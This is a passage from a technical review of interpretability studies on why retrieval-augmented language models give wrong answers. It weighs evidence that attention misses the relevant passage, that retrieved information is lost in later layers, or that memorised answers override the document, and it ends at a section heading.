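Ma and colleagues refer to the 500 as error cases. If all of them were errors, the correct token never ranked first in 218. Some of these may be cases of neglect or weak copying, since "Oslo" never ranks first in either. Others may be cases of strong memory, as when "Bergen" already has a score of 6 before the copying head adds 4 to "Oslo". The lens may also be inaccurate at some layers. The 218 therefore can't be taken as a count of neglect, nor the 282 as a count of loss.

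The model may also have answered some of the 500 cases correctly, because they are described only as involving a knowledge conflict. Any correct answers would be among the 218. If there were 100, the correct token would have led and then lost its lead in 282 of 400 errors, or 71%.

A more serious gap is that Ma and colleagues do not report how often a *wrong* token ranks first at an intermediate layer. Suppose a passage contains four plausible answers and two of them, picked at random, each lead at some layer. The right answer would be one of the two in half of all cases, which is not far below 56%. Ma and colleagues accept that some changes of rank may be legitimate reasoning steps. Comparing these cases with questions the model answers correctly would be useful. If a wrong answer leads at some layer in half of those as well, then a change of leader is an ordinary part of computing an answer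 rather than a sign of failure.

There is some evidence that a token can be clearly readable in a model's hidden states without being the answer the model gives. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studied models that reason in writing before they answer. In two model families, classifiers trained on hidden states just before the model mentioned a candidate answer were much better at recovering that candidate than the final answer, even though the candidate was wrong by design. The final answer was easier to recover in a different model and task, so the pattern isn't general.

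### Cancelling what opposes the document

Ma and colleagues also built a remedy, which tests their diagnosis. It has to work without access to the correct answer, so it first estimates which token the document supports.

To guess the target token, the method runs the model twice at each step, once with the full input and once with only the instructions. It compares every token's log-probability in the two runs at each of the last ten layers (five for summaries) and averages the differences. Among the tokens whose log-probability rises most with the full input, it favours those that occur in the context and receive a lot of attention in the last layer. The token with the highest combined score becomes the target.

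The second run omits both the document and the question, so a token can gain either because the document contains it or because the question elicits it from what the model learned in training. The attention term helps separate these two cases because it adds nothing for tokens that aren't in the context.

The method then finds every feed-forward layer whose output lowers the target's score, and adds a correction:

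$$\phi_l = -\alpha \, \frac{u_l \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2} \, w \qquad \text{wherever } u_l \cdot w < 0$$

Here $u_l$ is the output of the feed-forward layer at layer $l$, and $w$ is the vector that the final scoring step uses for the target token. The product $u_l \cdot w$ is the layer's direct contribution to the target's score. With $\alpha = 1$, the correction exactly cancels a negative contribution and leaves the rest of the layer's output unchanged. If feed-forward layers had lowered the score of "Oslo" by 2.5, the correction would raise it from 1.5 back to 4, above the score of 3 for "Bergen".

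The table gives the percentage of exactly matching answers on two of the six question-answering benchmarks. NQ-Swap replaces the correct name in each passage with a plausible alternative, and a model scores by following the altered passage. Context-aware decoding (CAD) is an older method that works only on the final output. It compares the next-token probabilities with and without the document and amplifies the difference.

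| Model | NQ: standard | NQ: CAD | NQ: CoRect | NQ-Swap: standard | NQ-Swap: CAD | NQ-Swap: CoRect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.5 | 67.3 | 72.7 | 70.5 | 79.4 | 80.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.7 | 68.2 | 71.2 | 60.7 | 80.1 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.3 | 33.5 | 56.3 | 44.5 | 65.7 | 70.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 44.2 | 46.9 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 74.6 | 76.5 |

CoRect raised average accuracy across all six benchmarks by 5 to 13 points, depending on the model. It also made Llama-3-8B's summaries more consistent with their sources, according to an automatic measure. The consistency score rose from 43.7 to 69.5 on TofuEval, a set of summaries on given topics, but only from 91.5 to 92.9 on CNN/DailyMail news articles.

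These gains are large, but they support the diagnosis less than they appear to, because the correction raises the target's score whatever caused the error. Suppose the document's answer, "Oslo", scores 4 and the memorized answer, "Bergen", scores 6. Half of the model's 32 feed-forward layers add 0.2 to "Oslo" and the other half subtract 0.2, so overall they don't suppress it. The correction cancels only the subtractions, so "Oslo" gains 3.2 and wins by 7.2 to 6. It has fixed the error even though the cause was a stronger memory and no information was lost.

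CAD's results suggest the same conclusion. On NQ-Swap, where document and memory conflict most directly, CAD achieves most of CoRect's improvement, and slightly exceeds it with Llama-3-8B, without changing the middle layers. CoRect has a clearer advantage on the unaltered questions, where CAD makes three of the four models worse.

Ma and colleagues also varied α on Natural Questions, and accuracy was highest at 1 and lower at 2. This is consistent with exact cancellation being the right treatment, though any boost is likely to have a best size. They then compared the layers their method flags with those identified by causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a question and then restores the clean state one layer at a time. If restoring a layer makes the correct answer *less* likely, they count the layer as interfering. Their method flagged more than 70% of these layers, but that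 figure is hard to interpret alone because a method that flagged every layer would find all of them.

### Heads that suppress copying

Attention heads, as well as feed-forward layers, could displace a document's answer as the top prediction. McDougall and colleagues studied a copy-suppression head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the score of a token from the context only when earlier layers already predict that token. In the logit lens, the token would therefore rank first and then fall, just as it would if feed-forward layers had displaced it.

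McDougall and colleagues used the head's weights to work out which tokens it attends to and how it changes their scores. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, predicting a token directed the head's attention to that token more strongly than to any other. For 84.7%, the attended token was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most. On ordinary web text, the same was true in 78% of the cases with strong attention. In one example, the text had mentioned a tourist area in Beijing and continued "A university in". The head lowered the score of "Beijing", and the correct next word was "Northeastern".

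Such a head would make attention weights misleading, because it attends strongly to the document's answer but lowers that answer's score. The attended-span test would count this as correct attention. Suppression can also cause experiments that remove copying heads to underestimate how much those heads contribute. When a researcher disables a copying head, the suppressing head has less to suppress, which compensates for some of the loss, so the output changes less than it otherwise would. In a task where GPT-2 Small had to complete a sentence with the right person's name, two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of this compensation.

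Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of Sun and colleagues' suggestion that copy suppression causes loss in RAG, in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* They gave GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B 10,000 prompts each, such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". Every prompt was based on a fact the model could complete correctly without the false statement. Following earlier work by Ortu and colleagues, they identified attention heads that favour the remembered fact and multiplied the attention these heads gave to the false answer in the prompt ("Indonesian" in this example). The models then gave the remembered answer more often. At very high multipliers, the models became unstable and gave neither answer.

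More attention to the word in the context therefore made the models less likely to repeat it. Campregher and colleagues also found that the same heads suppressed true statements in the prompt, so the heads seem to suppress copying in general. The effect varied with the subject matter, and more so in the larger model. In RAG, a head like this would make the model less likely to repeat what a document says, even when the document is accurate.

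Suppression also occurs in a more recent model. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) examines prompts in which a negation should make Gemma 3-12B drop its original answer. One head lowered that answer's score, which is useful here. Undoing the head's response to the answer's tokens made the answer about 14% more likely (a log-probability increase of 0.129), a modest effect. Neither this experiment nor Campregher and colleagues' used retrieved documents, so copy suppression remains a plausible cause of RAG errors but lacks direct evidence.

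### An answer overridden by its context

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports a cleaner experiment on a classification task. It compares two inputs that differ only in what might cause the loss, then swaps parts of the computation between them. The model sees eight labelled examples, such as "barks, fetches sticks: dog", and has to label a ninth. In the misleading condition, all eight have the label "cat" and the right answer is "dog". In the control condition, the labels are balanced. Six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters scored between 51% and 86% in the control condition and at most 12% in the misleading one.

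Liu applied the logit lens to Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. At layers 9 to 11, the right answer was ahead in almost 100% of cases, both with misleading labels and in the control condition. By layer 14, it was ahead in 0% of cases with misleading labels and 49% in the control condition. Liu interprets this as the model working out the right answer and then overriding it.

The near-perfect reading in the middle layers calls for some caution because Liu uses only items whose right answer is "dog" and counts a reading as correct if "dog" scores higher than "cat". Middle layers that favoured "dog" for every input would also reach 100%. The control condition gives some reason to suspect this, since half of its correct readings disappeared too. Liu also ran the reverse design, with "dog" labels and "cat" items, and the models' final answers collapsed in the same way. Reading the middle layers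 on those items would show whether they distinguish the two animals.

The causal evidence comes from activation patching. Liu ran Pythia-1B on a control prompt, saved the output of the attention heads at layers 7, 10 and 11, and inserted it at the same layers while the model processed the misleading prompt. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 it had on the control prompt. This set of layers ranked second among all 560 possible sets of three, and the average set closed 18% of the gap between the two prompts. In Llama-3.2-1B, patching five layers closed 89% of the gap.

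So attention in a few layers is enough to decide between the two answers. It is less certain that patching recovers an answer the model had lost. Only the control prompt contains the label "dog", and Liu found that the heads involved promote labels in general. The inserted output may therefore carry "dog" over from the control prompt.

The experiment also shows that the right answer can lead at one layer and lose that lead later without stored knowledge causing the drop. Swapping the feed-forward output closed 6% of the gap at layer 7 and none of it at layer 11. The labels in the context displaced the right answer through attention. This is more like the errors in the Seekr test, where models answered from another year's financial statement, than like a conflict between document and memory. If some of CoRect's 282 cases are of this kind, their cause is not in the feed-forward layers.

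### Parallels in models that read images

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, have a similar problem. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found that the deeper layers in several model families attended much more to the image regions human annotators had marked as evidence than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Magnifying What Matters*, came closer to RAG by turning HotpotQA passages into images of text. Attention to the evidence was almost as strong in wrong answers as in right ones. Enlarging the evidence by half changed Qwen3-VL-8B's answers from wrong to right on 21.9% of 1,000 questions and from right to wrong on 5.5%. The corrected answers were about a third of its original errors, though larger print is also easier to read and takes up more of the image. Veikherman, Ventura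 and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, trained classifiers to detect whether a model's image tokens contained the colour, material or shape in question. They estimate that the evidence was there in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. But these tokens come before the question in the input, so they can contain the evidence even if no head retrieved it for the answer, which would be neglect. Consistent with that, raising attention to the relevant object corrected 25.2% of the errors where the evidence was detectable, against 12% of the others. Interventions on heads give some causal support for a failure inside the model. In *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026), disabling selected heads reduced hallucination in five models, while disabling the same number of random heads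 had little effect.

### Knowing where the answer is

The same distinction between information stored somewhere in the input and information that has reached the answer matters for text. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) examined the last token's state, which information must reach to affect the next word. They had Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma answer a question from 30 documents, only one of which was relevant, and, in a second task, return the value paired with one of 100 random identifiers. For each layer, they trained a simple classifier to predict the relevant item's position in the input from the last token's state.

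Lu and colleagues write that models "know but don't tell". In the lookup task, the classifier at the best layer was almost always right, even when the model returned the wrong value or replied that the item was missing. With documents, too, the best classifier was right more often than the model.

The lookup task uses random identifiers, which helps because the model can't have a rival answer in memory. But the classifier recovers only the document's position, not the answer. In the shipping example, it could tell that the notice is the seventh document, but not that the notice mentions Oslo. A head that attended to the notice but copied very little from it might leave the same trace. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may locate a document and still fail to use its content in the answer. Their result is therefore evidence against neglect, but it fits weak copying at least as well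 as later loss.

They also found that the later the layer at which the classifier performed best, the less often the model answered correctly. The model needed more layers to locate items in the middle of the input than items at the start. Locating an item late may cause errors by leaving fewer layers in which to fetch and use its content. Alternatively, the item's position could cause the delay and the error separately.

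Other researchers have decoded the supplied fact itself from the model's internal state. In *Legible Failures* (2026), the prompt supplies a fact that changes on every trial, so stored knowledge can't explain a wrong answer. The correct fact could sometimes be decoded when the model's output was wrong, and a mismatch between the decoded fact and the output was used to flag errors. This worked better than sampling several answers and checking whether they agree, but not clearly better than the entropy of the model's predictions, a simple measure of uncertainty.

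A classifier may also be able to read a fact that the model isn't using. The classifier is trained to find any pattern that predicts the answer, and the model's later layers may not respond to that pattern. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), which tracks the gap between readable and expressed information as a model learns, likewise cautions that decoding alone doesn't identify how the model gets from information to output. If later layers never used the pattern, the information wasn't removed but was in a form that had no effect on the next word.

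### Perfect recitation and wrong answers

A model can also show that it has access to a text by repeating it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted thousands of irrelevant tokens between the information and the question in short problems. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems without a mistake, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. In another example, where the filler was 25,000 spaces, the model correctly restated that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1 and that x3 is x2 plus 46. It then worked out that x2 is 100, but concluded that it could not determine x3 because it did not have the value of x2.

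Recitation doesn't settle where attention falls when the model solves a problem, because Du and colleagues tested the two separately. They therefore ran a stricter version in which the model could attend only to the information and the question. The filler still took up space but was invisible. Accuracy fell anyway:

| Model and task | No filler | 30,000 hidden tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, adding three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% |
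| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 62.8% | 41.7% |
| Mistral-7B, adding three of 50 listed numbers | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| Mistral-7B, multiple choice | 53.8% | 42.0% |

Distraction by irrelevant text can't explain these errors, but attention to the wrong part of the relevant text still could. In the addition task, the visible text lists 50 numbers, and an attention head can pick out the wrong one. Distance may make this more likely, because these models take the distance between two tokens into account when matching queries with keys. Du and colleagues suspect that models learn a bias towards certain positions during training.

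When the model recited the relevant text and then solved the problem from the recitation alone, it regained much of the accuracy it had lost to filler. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. The model could evidently retrieve the information, but recitation helps equally whether the model originally failed to attend to the text or failed to use it.

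The shortest filler in these experiments was 3,750 tokens, while the average context in RAGTruth has 381 words, so length is less likely to explain the errors that Sun and colleagues studied.

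## The case that attention misses the right passage

On the neglect view, the usual problem is that no attention head picks up the relevant fact, such as "Oslo" in the notice, so the fact never reaches the later layers. Only attention can carry a fact from the document to the answer, and a small share of the heads seem to carry most of them. When those heads attend to other text, the model can give the document's answer only by remembering or guessing it.

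### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for these heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test. A sentence (the needle) sits somewhere in a long unrelated text, and the model has to repeat it in answer to a question. One needle recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park as the ideal way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco. A head gets credit for a token if the token it attends to most is part of the needle and is also the token the model writes. Its retrieval score is the share of the needle that it copies in this way:

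$$\text{retrieval score of head } h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copied. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. In open models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families, 3% to 6% of heads were retrieval heads, and 45% to 73% scored zero.

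The researchers then disabled ("masked") the top-scoring heads. Masking 50 of them, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50. Masking 50 random heads lowered scores much less. The models still wrote fluently without their retrieval heads, but one recommended the Golden Gate Bridge, which was not the answer in the text it was given.

The effect was smaller on ordinary questions. Wu and colleagues had Mistral-7B answer questions about news articles too recent to be in its training data. Masking retrieval heads lowered its F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the right answer, by 9.2% in one setting and 23.1% in another. The model kept most of its score, so either other heads can retrieve some of the information or some of the answers were easy to guess.

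Some errors occurred with every head intact. When a model returned irrelevant text, its retrieval heads were attending to the wrong section. When it made something up, they attended mostly to the first token of the input. Heads often attend to that token when nothing else in the input is relevant to them, so when a retrieval head does this, there is probably no match. *AttnComp* (2025) reports a related pattern, in which attention to the first token of the context rises as the context becomes less relevant to the question.

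These are direct observations of neglect, but Wu and colleagues do not report how many errors followed each pattern. They also say that retrieval heads are inactive when a model hallucinates, which is partly true by definition. If a head attended to "Oslo" while the model wrote "Bergen", its score would not rise, because the score requires the two tokens to match. Only the observations of where attention went can distinguish a head that missed the passage from one whose contribution was overridden later.

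### Whether the same heads serve every question

Wu and colleagues found that 12 heads in a long-context version of Llama-2-7B were active in every test, while weaker heads responded only to some needles or to parts of them. Later work suggests that the set of active heads is less fixed than this.

In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) used 70 realistic examples to score each head by how much attention it sends from the question's tokens to the relevant documents. The older score required a head to copy a word exactly. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads by the new score were also in the top 32 by the older one. Masking the new set almost eliminated performance on the needle test and reduced it more than masking the old set did, even though the older method had used that test to choose its heads.

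The new set of heads also transferred between tasks. Heads chosen on long chat histories ranked passages from books well, and heads chosen with 32,000-token inputs still worked at 128,000 tokens.

That success poses a problem for the neglect view, because the heads could pick out the right passages in inputs that the model handled badly. In Llama-3.2-3B, the ten chat passages that the heads ranked highest included 86.1% of the relevant ones. The model scored 28.1 when it answered from the whole chat history and 48.6 when it received only those ten. For claims about books, the top five passages included 94.6% of the relevant ones, but giving the model only those five did not raise its score (24.4, against 25.2 with the full text). The rankings somewhat overstate how well the heads' raw attention finds relevant passages, because the researchers first subtracted the attention that each passage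 attracts when the question is replaced by "N/A".

These measurements also suggest that a fact can travel from the document to the answer indirectly. One attention head can move the fact into the state of a question token, and another can retrieve it from there when the model starts to write. A researcher who checks only the attention from the answer back to the document would then wrongly conclude that the model had missed the fact.

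Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, tracked retrieval heads token by token as models repeated random identifiers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 of the 1,024 heads met the copying criterion at any one step, but 238 met it at some point. Of the heads active at either of two consecutive tokens, only 28% were active at both. Lin and colleagues then ran each step twice, first to find the active heads and then with those heads masked. Masking the active heads did far more damage than masking an equal number of the usual top heads or of random ones. When they masked 20 active heads, accuracy fell from 100% to zero, although several of the usual top heads became active in their place. They got similar results on HotpotQA, where they defined a retrieval head by the share of its attention on the supporting facts.

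So the heads that matter for one word may not matter for the next. This weakens any measurement based on a fixed list of heads, such as the 32 copying heads that Sun and colleagues disturbed with noise. Averaging over all heads has a different problem, because about 99% of them retrieve nothing at a given step.

Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024) argue in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* that having the right retrieval heads is necessary but not sufficient. They trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to handle longer inputs, using either real or artificial examples. The more closely a model's retrieval scores resembled those of a model trained on real data, the better it performed. But some artificial data trained largely the same heads and still gave worse results.

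### Facts in the middle

Models often answer less accurately when the relevant document is in the middle of a long input than when it is at either end. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, connected this "lost in the middle" problem to attention. They gave Vicuna-7B 20 documents retrieved for a question, with the answer in the tenth, and examined the cases it got wrong. Average attention was high for the first and last documents and low for those between, even when they shuffled the documents. In 74% of the errors, the document that most resembled the model's response was among the half of the documents that received the most attention.

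Hsieh and colleagues modelled the attention on a document as a sum:

$$\text{attention}(d, k) = \text{relevance}(d) + \text{bias}(k) + \text{noise}$$

where d is the document and k its position. To estimate the bias, they put the same dummy document at each position and recorded how much attention it received. Subtracting that amount leaves an estimate of relevance.

Correcting for position made attention a much better guide to which document held the answer. With the answer in the middle of 20 documents, raw attention ranked the right document in its top three only 20.5% of the time, slightly above the 15% expected by chance. Corrected attention did so 68.3% of the time. Hsieh and colleagues then changed the model's attention weights to follow the corrected values while it answered. When the right document was in the middle, accuracy rose by 6 to 15 percentage points in Vicuna-7B and Tulu-2-7B.

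This is stronger support for neglect than the masking results, because it starts with errors the models made on their own and corrects some of them by changing only the attention. It isn't conclusive, because extra attention to "Oslo" could also help it override a slightly stronger memory of "Bergen", even if the head was already attending to the right word. The averages also cover every head, so the U shape may not hold for the few that retrieve the answer from the document.

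The design of transformers may be part of the cause. A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first tokens can influence every later state and have many routes to the answer, while the last tokens have very short ones. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives from the architecture alone that influence is U-shaped before any training, with tokens in the middle affecting the output least. In a model with half a billion parameters, this dip became relatively deeper over the first 100 training steps. Hsieh and colleagues leave the cause open and mention training data and the optimisation process as other possibilities.

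A later test found limits to correcting the bias. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, report experiments that an automated research system designed, ran and wrote up. The experiments used attention sorting, in which the model starts to answer, a program adds up the attention on each document and moves the most-attended documents to the end, and the model answers again. With about 166 documents (28,000 tokens), a single sort raised the accuracy of a long-context Llama-2-7B from 72.8% to 94.8%. Correcting for position before sorting made no difference. In another version of Llama-2-7B with a strong bias towards recent text, the correction raised accuracy from 47.2% to 55.8%, but sorting five times reached 70.7%.

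Moving documents around removed about four-fifths of the first model's errors, so position was clearly the problem in most of them. However, one sort put the right document at an average place of 165 out of 166, so the heads must usually have given it more attention than nearly all the other documents, even when the model answered wrongly.

### Attention that is correct but too weak

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DySCO*, give an explanation that fits this result. Their task lists the connections in a network and asks for the path between two points. Each point on the path has only one way out, so the model only has to find the next connection at each step. As the input grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, its retrieval heads (chosen using Zhang, Yin and colleagues' method) still ranked the right connection in the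 top 5%. But the amount of attention on it fell sharply, roughly in line with accuracy, and Ye and colleagues describe the signal as diluted.

Dilution follows from the softmax function, which gives each token a weight proportional to the exponential of its raw score. Suppose this exponential is 2,000 for "Oslo" and 1 for every other token. "Oslo" gets 2,000 / 2,500, or 80% of the attention, when the input has 500 other tokens, but only 2,000 / 20,000, or 10%, when it has 18,000. "Oslo" is the top-ranked token in both cases, which match the healthy case and the neglect case from the first worked example.

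Whether this counts as neglect depends on whether attention is measured by rank or by weight. The head ranked the right word first but gave it so little weight that it passed on almost none of the word's information. The attended-span test used by Sun and colleagues measured rank, so it would miss dilution.

Ye and colleagues also tested a remedy that used the retrieval heads to select relevant tokens at each step, then added a constant to those tokens' raw attention scores in every head. Without any training, this improved results on two demanding benchmarks by up to a relative 25% at 128,000 tokens. The model's own heads already favoured the selected tokens, so the gains suggest that some errors come from too little attention to the right text rather than from attention to the wrong text.

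### Position effects in recent models

The middle effect has nearly disappeared from large models in short question answering. Li, Li and colleagues placed the relevant document at five different positions among 20 documents, with 500 questions per language (*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, 2026). The table gives the gap in percentage points between the best and worst positions for models answering without extended reasoning.

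| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

GPT-3.5 lost more than 20 points when the right document was in the middle of its input. Most newer models still score slightly higher when it is at the start or end, but a gap of 2 points is only about ten questions out of 500. DeepSeek models' scores varied even less with position when the models reasoned at length before answering. The test was fairly easy, because Li and colleagues drew the other 19 documents at random, whereas a real search returns documents that resemble the right one.

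Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, tested models with surrounding text that was harder to ignore. They compared accuracy on school mathematics problems placed at the end or in the middle of other text, with 50 problems per condition. When the filler was similar problems with worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash lost 12 points in the middle position at 8,000 tokens, 24 at 32,000 and 88 at 64,000. Three of four newer models stayed within 6 points at the longest length, but all four lost between 16 and 56 points when the filler was similar problems without solutions. At 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their normal accuracy, so they evidently could solve the problems.

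The text that these models failed to use was the problem itself. In RAG, the question usually comes last and only the evidence can get lost in the middle, so the losses there may not be the same size. In *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of long documents, the effect of position depended on the task. Accuracy was lowest for answers in the middle when models had to find words or paragraphs, but most models did best in the middle when they had to fill in a missing sentence. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a finding by Cuconasu and colleagues that position makes little difference in practical RAG, because the same bias also affects distracting passages.

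### Detectors based on attention to the context

Another line of evidence comes from detectors that predict hallucination from attention alone. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compared the attention that each head gives to the supplied context with the attention it gives to the words the model has already written:

$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{context}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{context}} + \bar{A}_{\text{new}}}$$

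The ratio's two terms are the head's average attention weight per context token and per newly written token. Llama-2-7B-chat has 1,024 heads, so each token it writes has 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues averaged each head's ratios over a stretch of text and trained a logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of these averages, to predict whether the stretch contained a hallucination. They used 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to Natural Questions, all labeled by GPT-4o.

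When Chuang and colleagues marked out the hallucinated stretches in advance, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.912 on questions and 0.888 on summaries. A detector trained on one task and tested on the other reached 0.853 and 0.820. With a sliding window of eight tokens, which is closer to practical use, the transfer scores fell to about 0.66. They also used the detector to choose among eight candidate continuations as the model wrote, which raised the share of correct summaries on a second news dataset, XSum, from 49.0% to 58.6%.

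The ratio depends on the length of the response as well as on how attention is divided. Suppose a head always puts 60% of its attention on a 500-token context and 40% on the response. The ratio is 0.06 after 20 response tokens and 0.23 after 100, because the same 40% is spread over more tokens. The detector may therefore pick up how long the response is so far, as well as how much attention the document receives. Chuang and colleagues' "context" can also include the instructions and the question as well as the document.

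Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *AggTruth*, measured only the attention on the retrieved passage. They tried four features for each head and each generated token. *Sum* is the total attention on the passage, and *Entropy* measures how spread out that attention is. *CosSim* is the similarity between a head's attention pattern and those of the other heads in its layer, and *JS-Div* is the distance between a head's pattern and the layer's average. A passage's share of the attention shrinks as the response grows, so they also gave the detector the passage's share of the total input length.

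They tested four models on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA and on two sets of news summaries. GPT-4o again supplied the labels, and its agreement with a human expert on 75 samples was fairly good (Cohen's kappa of 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The table gives AUROC on eight-token windows. Each detector was trained on one dataset and tested on others.

| Model and feature | Questions → questions | Questions → summaries | Summaries → summaries | Summaries → questions |
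|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Lookback Lens (retrained) | 0.752 | 0.643, 0.681 | 0.700 | 0.523, 0.521 |
| Llama-2-7B, Sum | 0.723 | 0.670, 0.710 | 0.706 | 0.724, 0.660 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JS-Div | 0.845 | 0.689, 0.722 | 0.715 | 0.766, 0.853 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, JS-Div | 0.712 | 0.674, 0.647 | 0.703 | 0.702, 0.636 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Sum | 0.742 | 0.625, 0.609 | 0.617 | 0.749, 0.625 |

Lookback Lens did little better than guessing when transferred from summaries to questions, while total attention to the passage transferred better. Matys and colleagues also compared each head's average attention to the passage in accurate and hallucinated text. For most models and datasets, it was significantly higher in accurate text.

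### Less attention to the document, or a missed passage

These results support the claim that hallucination tends to occur with less attention to the context as a whole. The neglect view depends on a narrower claim, that the heads missed the passage with the answer, which the detectors can't test. In the shipping example, a head could put 90% of its attention on the notice, all of it on a paragraph about freight rates. It would get a high *Sum* but put no attention on "Oslo". Another head could put only 30% of its attention on the notice, all of it on "Oslo", and get a low *Sum* while retrieving the right word. Entropy would separate a focused head from an unfocused one, but it doesn't depend on which tokens the head is focused on.

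Low attention to the context can also be a result of the error. Matys and colleagues describe each token with the attention recorded one step later, after the model has written it. Once a model has written "Bergen", which isn't in the notice, its heads may attend less to the notice because less of it relates to the next word. *LEMON* (2026) explains that Lookback Lens uses the attention that produced the token, which avoids this problem for the first wrong token. But Lookback Lens averages over a stretch of text, and in a long hallucinated stretch most of the measurements come after the first mistake. Attention might also be low because of the kind of text the model is writing, since an unsupported addition has no source passage to attend to.

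### Necessary is not the same as usual

The main objection to the neglect view is that the masking experiments don't show that real errors come from retrieval heads failing. They show that a model can't repeat a fact when those heads are disabled, which would be just as true if the heads never failed on their own and every real error came from a later layer. This limit is even clearer in Lin and colleagues' version, because they selected heads that were attending to the right token and then removed them.

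To find out how often neglect occurs, researchers would have to compare where the retrieval heads attend in ordinary wrong answers and in ordinary right ones. The few such results don't suggest that complete misses are the norm. In Sun and colleagues' test, GPT-4o classified the most-attended span as irrelevant in 22.5% of cases. In Ye and colleagues' task, the heads mostly ranked the right item highly even when accuracy was poor.

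Repair experiments give another rough estimate. When Hsieh and colleagues corrected the attention of 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, the models answered 6 to 15 more questions in every 100 correctly when the relevant passage was in the middle of the context, where they did worst. Misdirected or weak attention therefore probably contributed to at least that many errors there.

### When neglect is more likely

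Long inputs have the clearest effect. As the input grows, attention is spread over more tokens, which alone reduces the weight on the right one. Ye and colleagues measured this decline in the retrieval heads. MiMo-v2-Flash's growing losses in the middle position are consistent with this explanation, but they were measured from the model's outputs, not its attention.

Similar documents also compete for attention. If the shipping notice has one near-copy from another year, and the city names in the two match equally well, the weight on "Oslo" falls from 80% to 2,000 / 4,500, or 44%. With four near-copies, it falls to 19%, even in a short input. Among the first five models that Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched text in the filler, compared with 22% at the end. Models that take their answers from neighbouring problems have probably attended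 to those problems, although the researchers did not measure attention. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with extended reasoning than without. Without it, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38% of these questions. In 28%, it had cited documents but left out the most relevant one, and only this second failure looks like neglect.

Questions that combine several facts give the heads more chances to fail. A model that finds the right connection 90% of the time will complete a four-step path only 66% of the time. Wu and colleagues found that masking retrieval heads seriously harmed Mistral-7B's performance when it reasoned step by step, which required it to keep returning to the input, but had little effect when it answered the same kinds of questions directly. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks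 at Million-Token Context?* (2026), earlier research found that the middle effect persists when a model must combine separate facts. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on length, because a model can retrieve every fact and still combine them wrongly.

Sun and colleagues studied short RAGTruth inputs, to which few of these conditions applied. Models should miss the right passage relatively rarely in such inputs, so the result is a poor guide to systems that give a model dozens of similar documents.

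## The case that stored knowledge decides the outcome

Neglect and information loss both concern what happens to the document's answer. The third view holds that the strength of the rival answer matters just as much. In one version of the shipping example, "Oslo" keeps its full score and "Bergen" still wins. Sun and colleagues partly agree. They attribute RAG hallucination both to the loss of retrieved information and to some feed-forward layers adding too much parametric knowledge to the residual stream. Ma and colleagues merge the two causes, since they think feed-forward layers overwrite the document's answer with a remembered one.

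### The Parametric Knowledge Score

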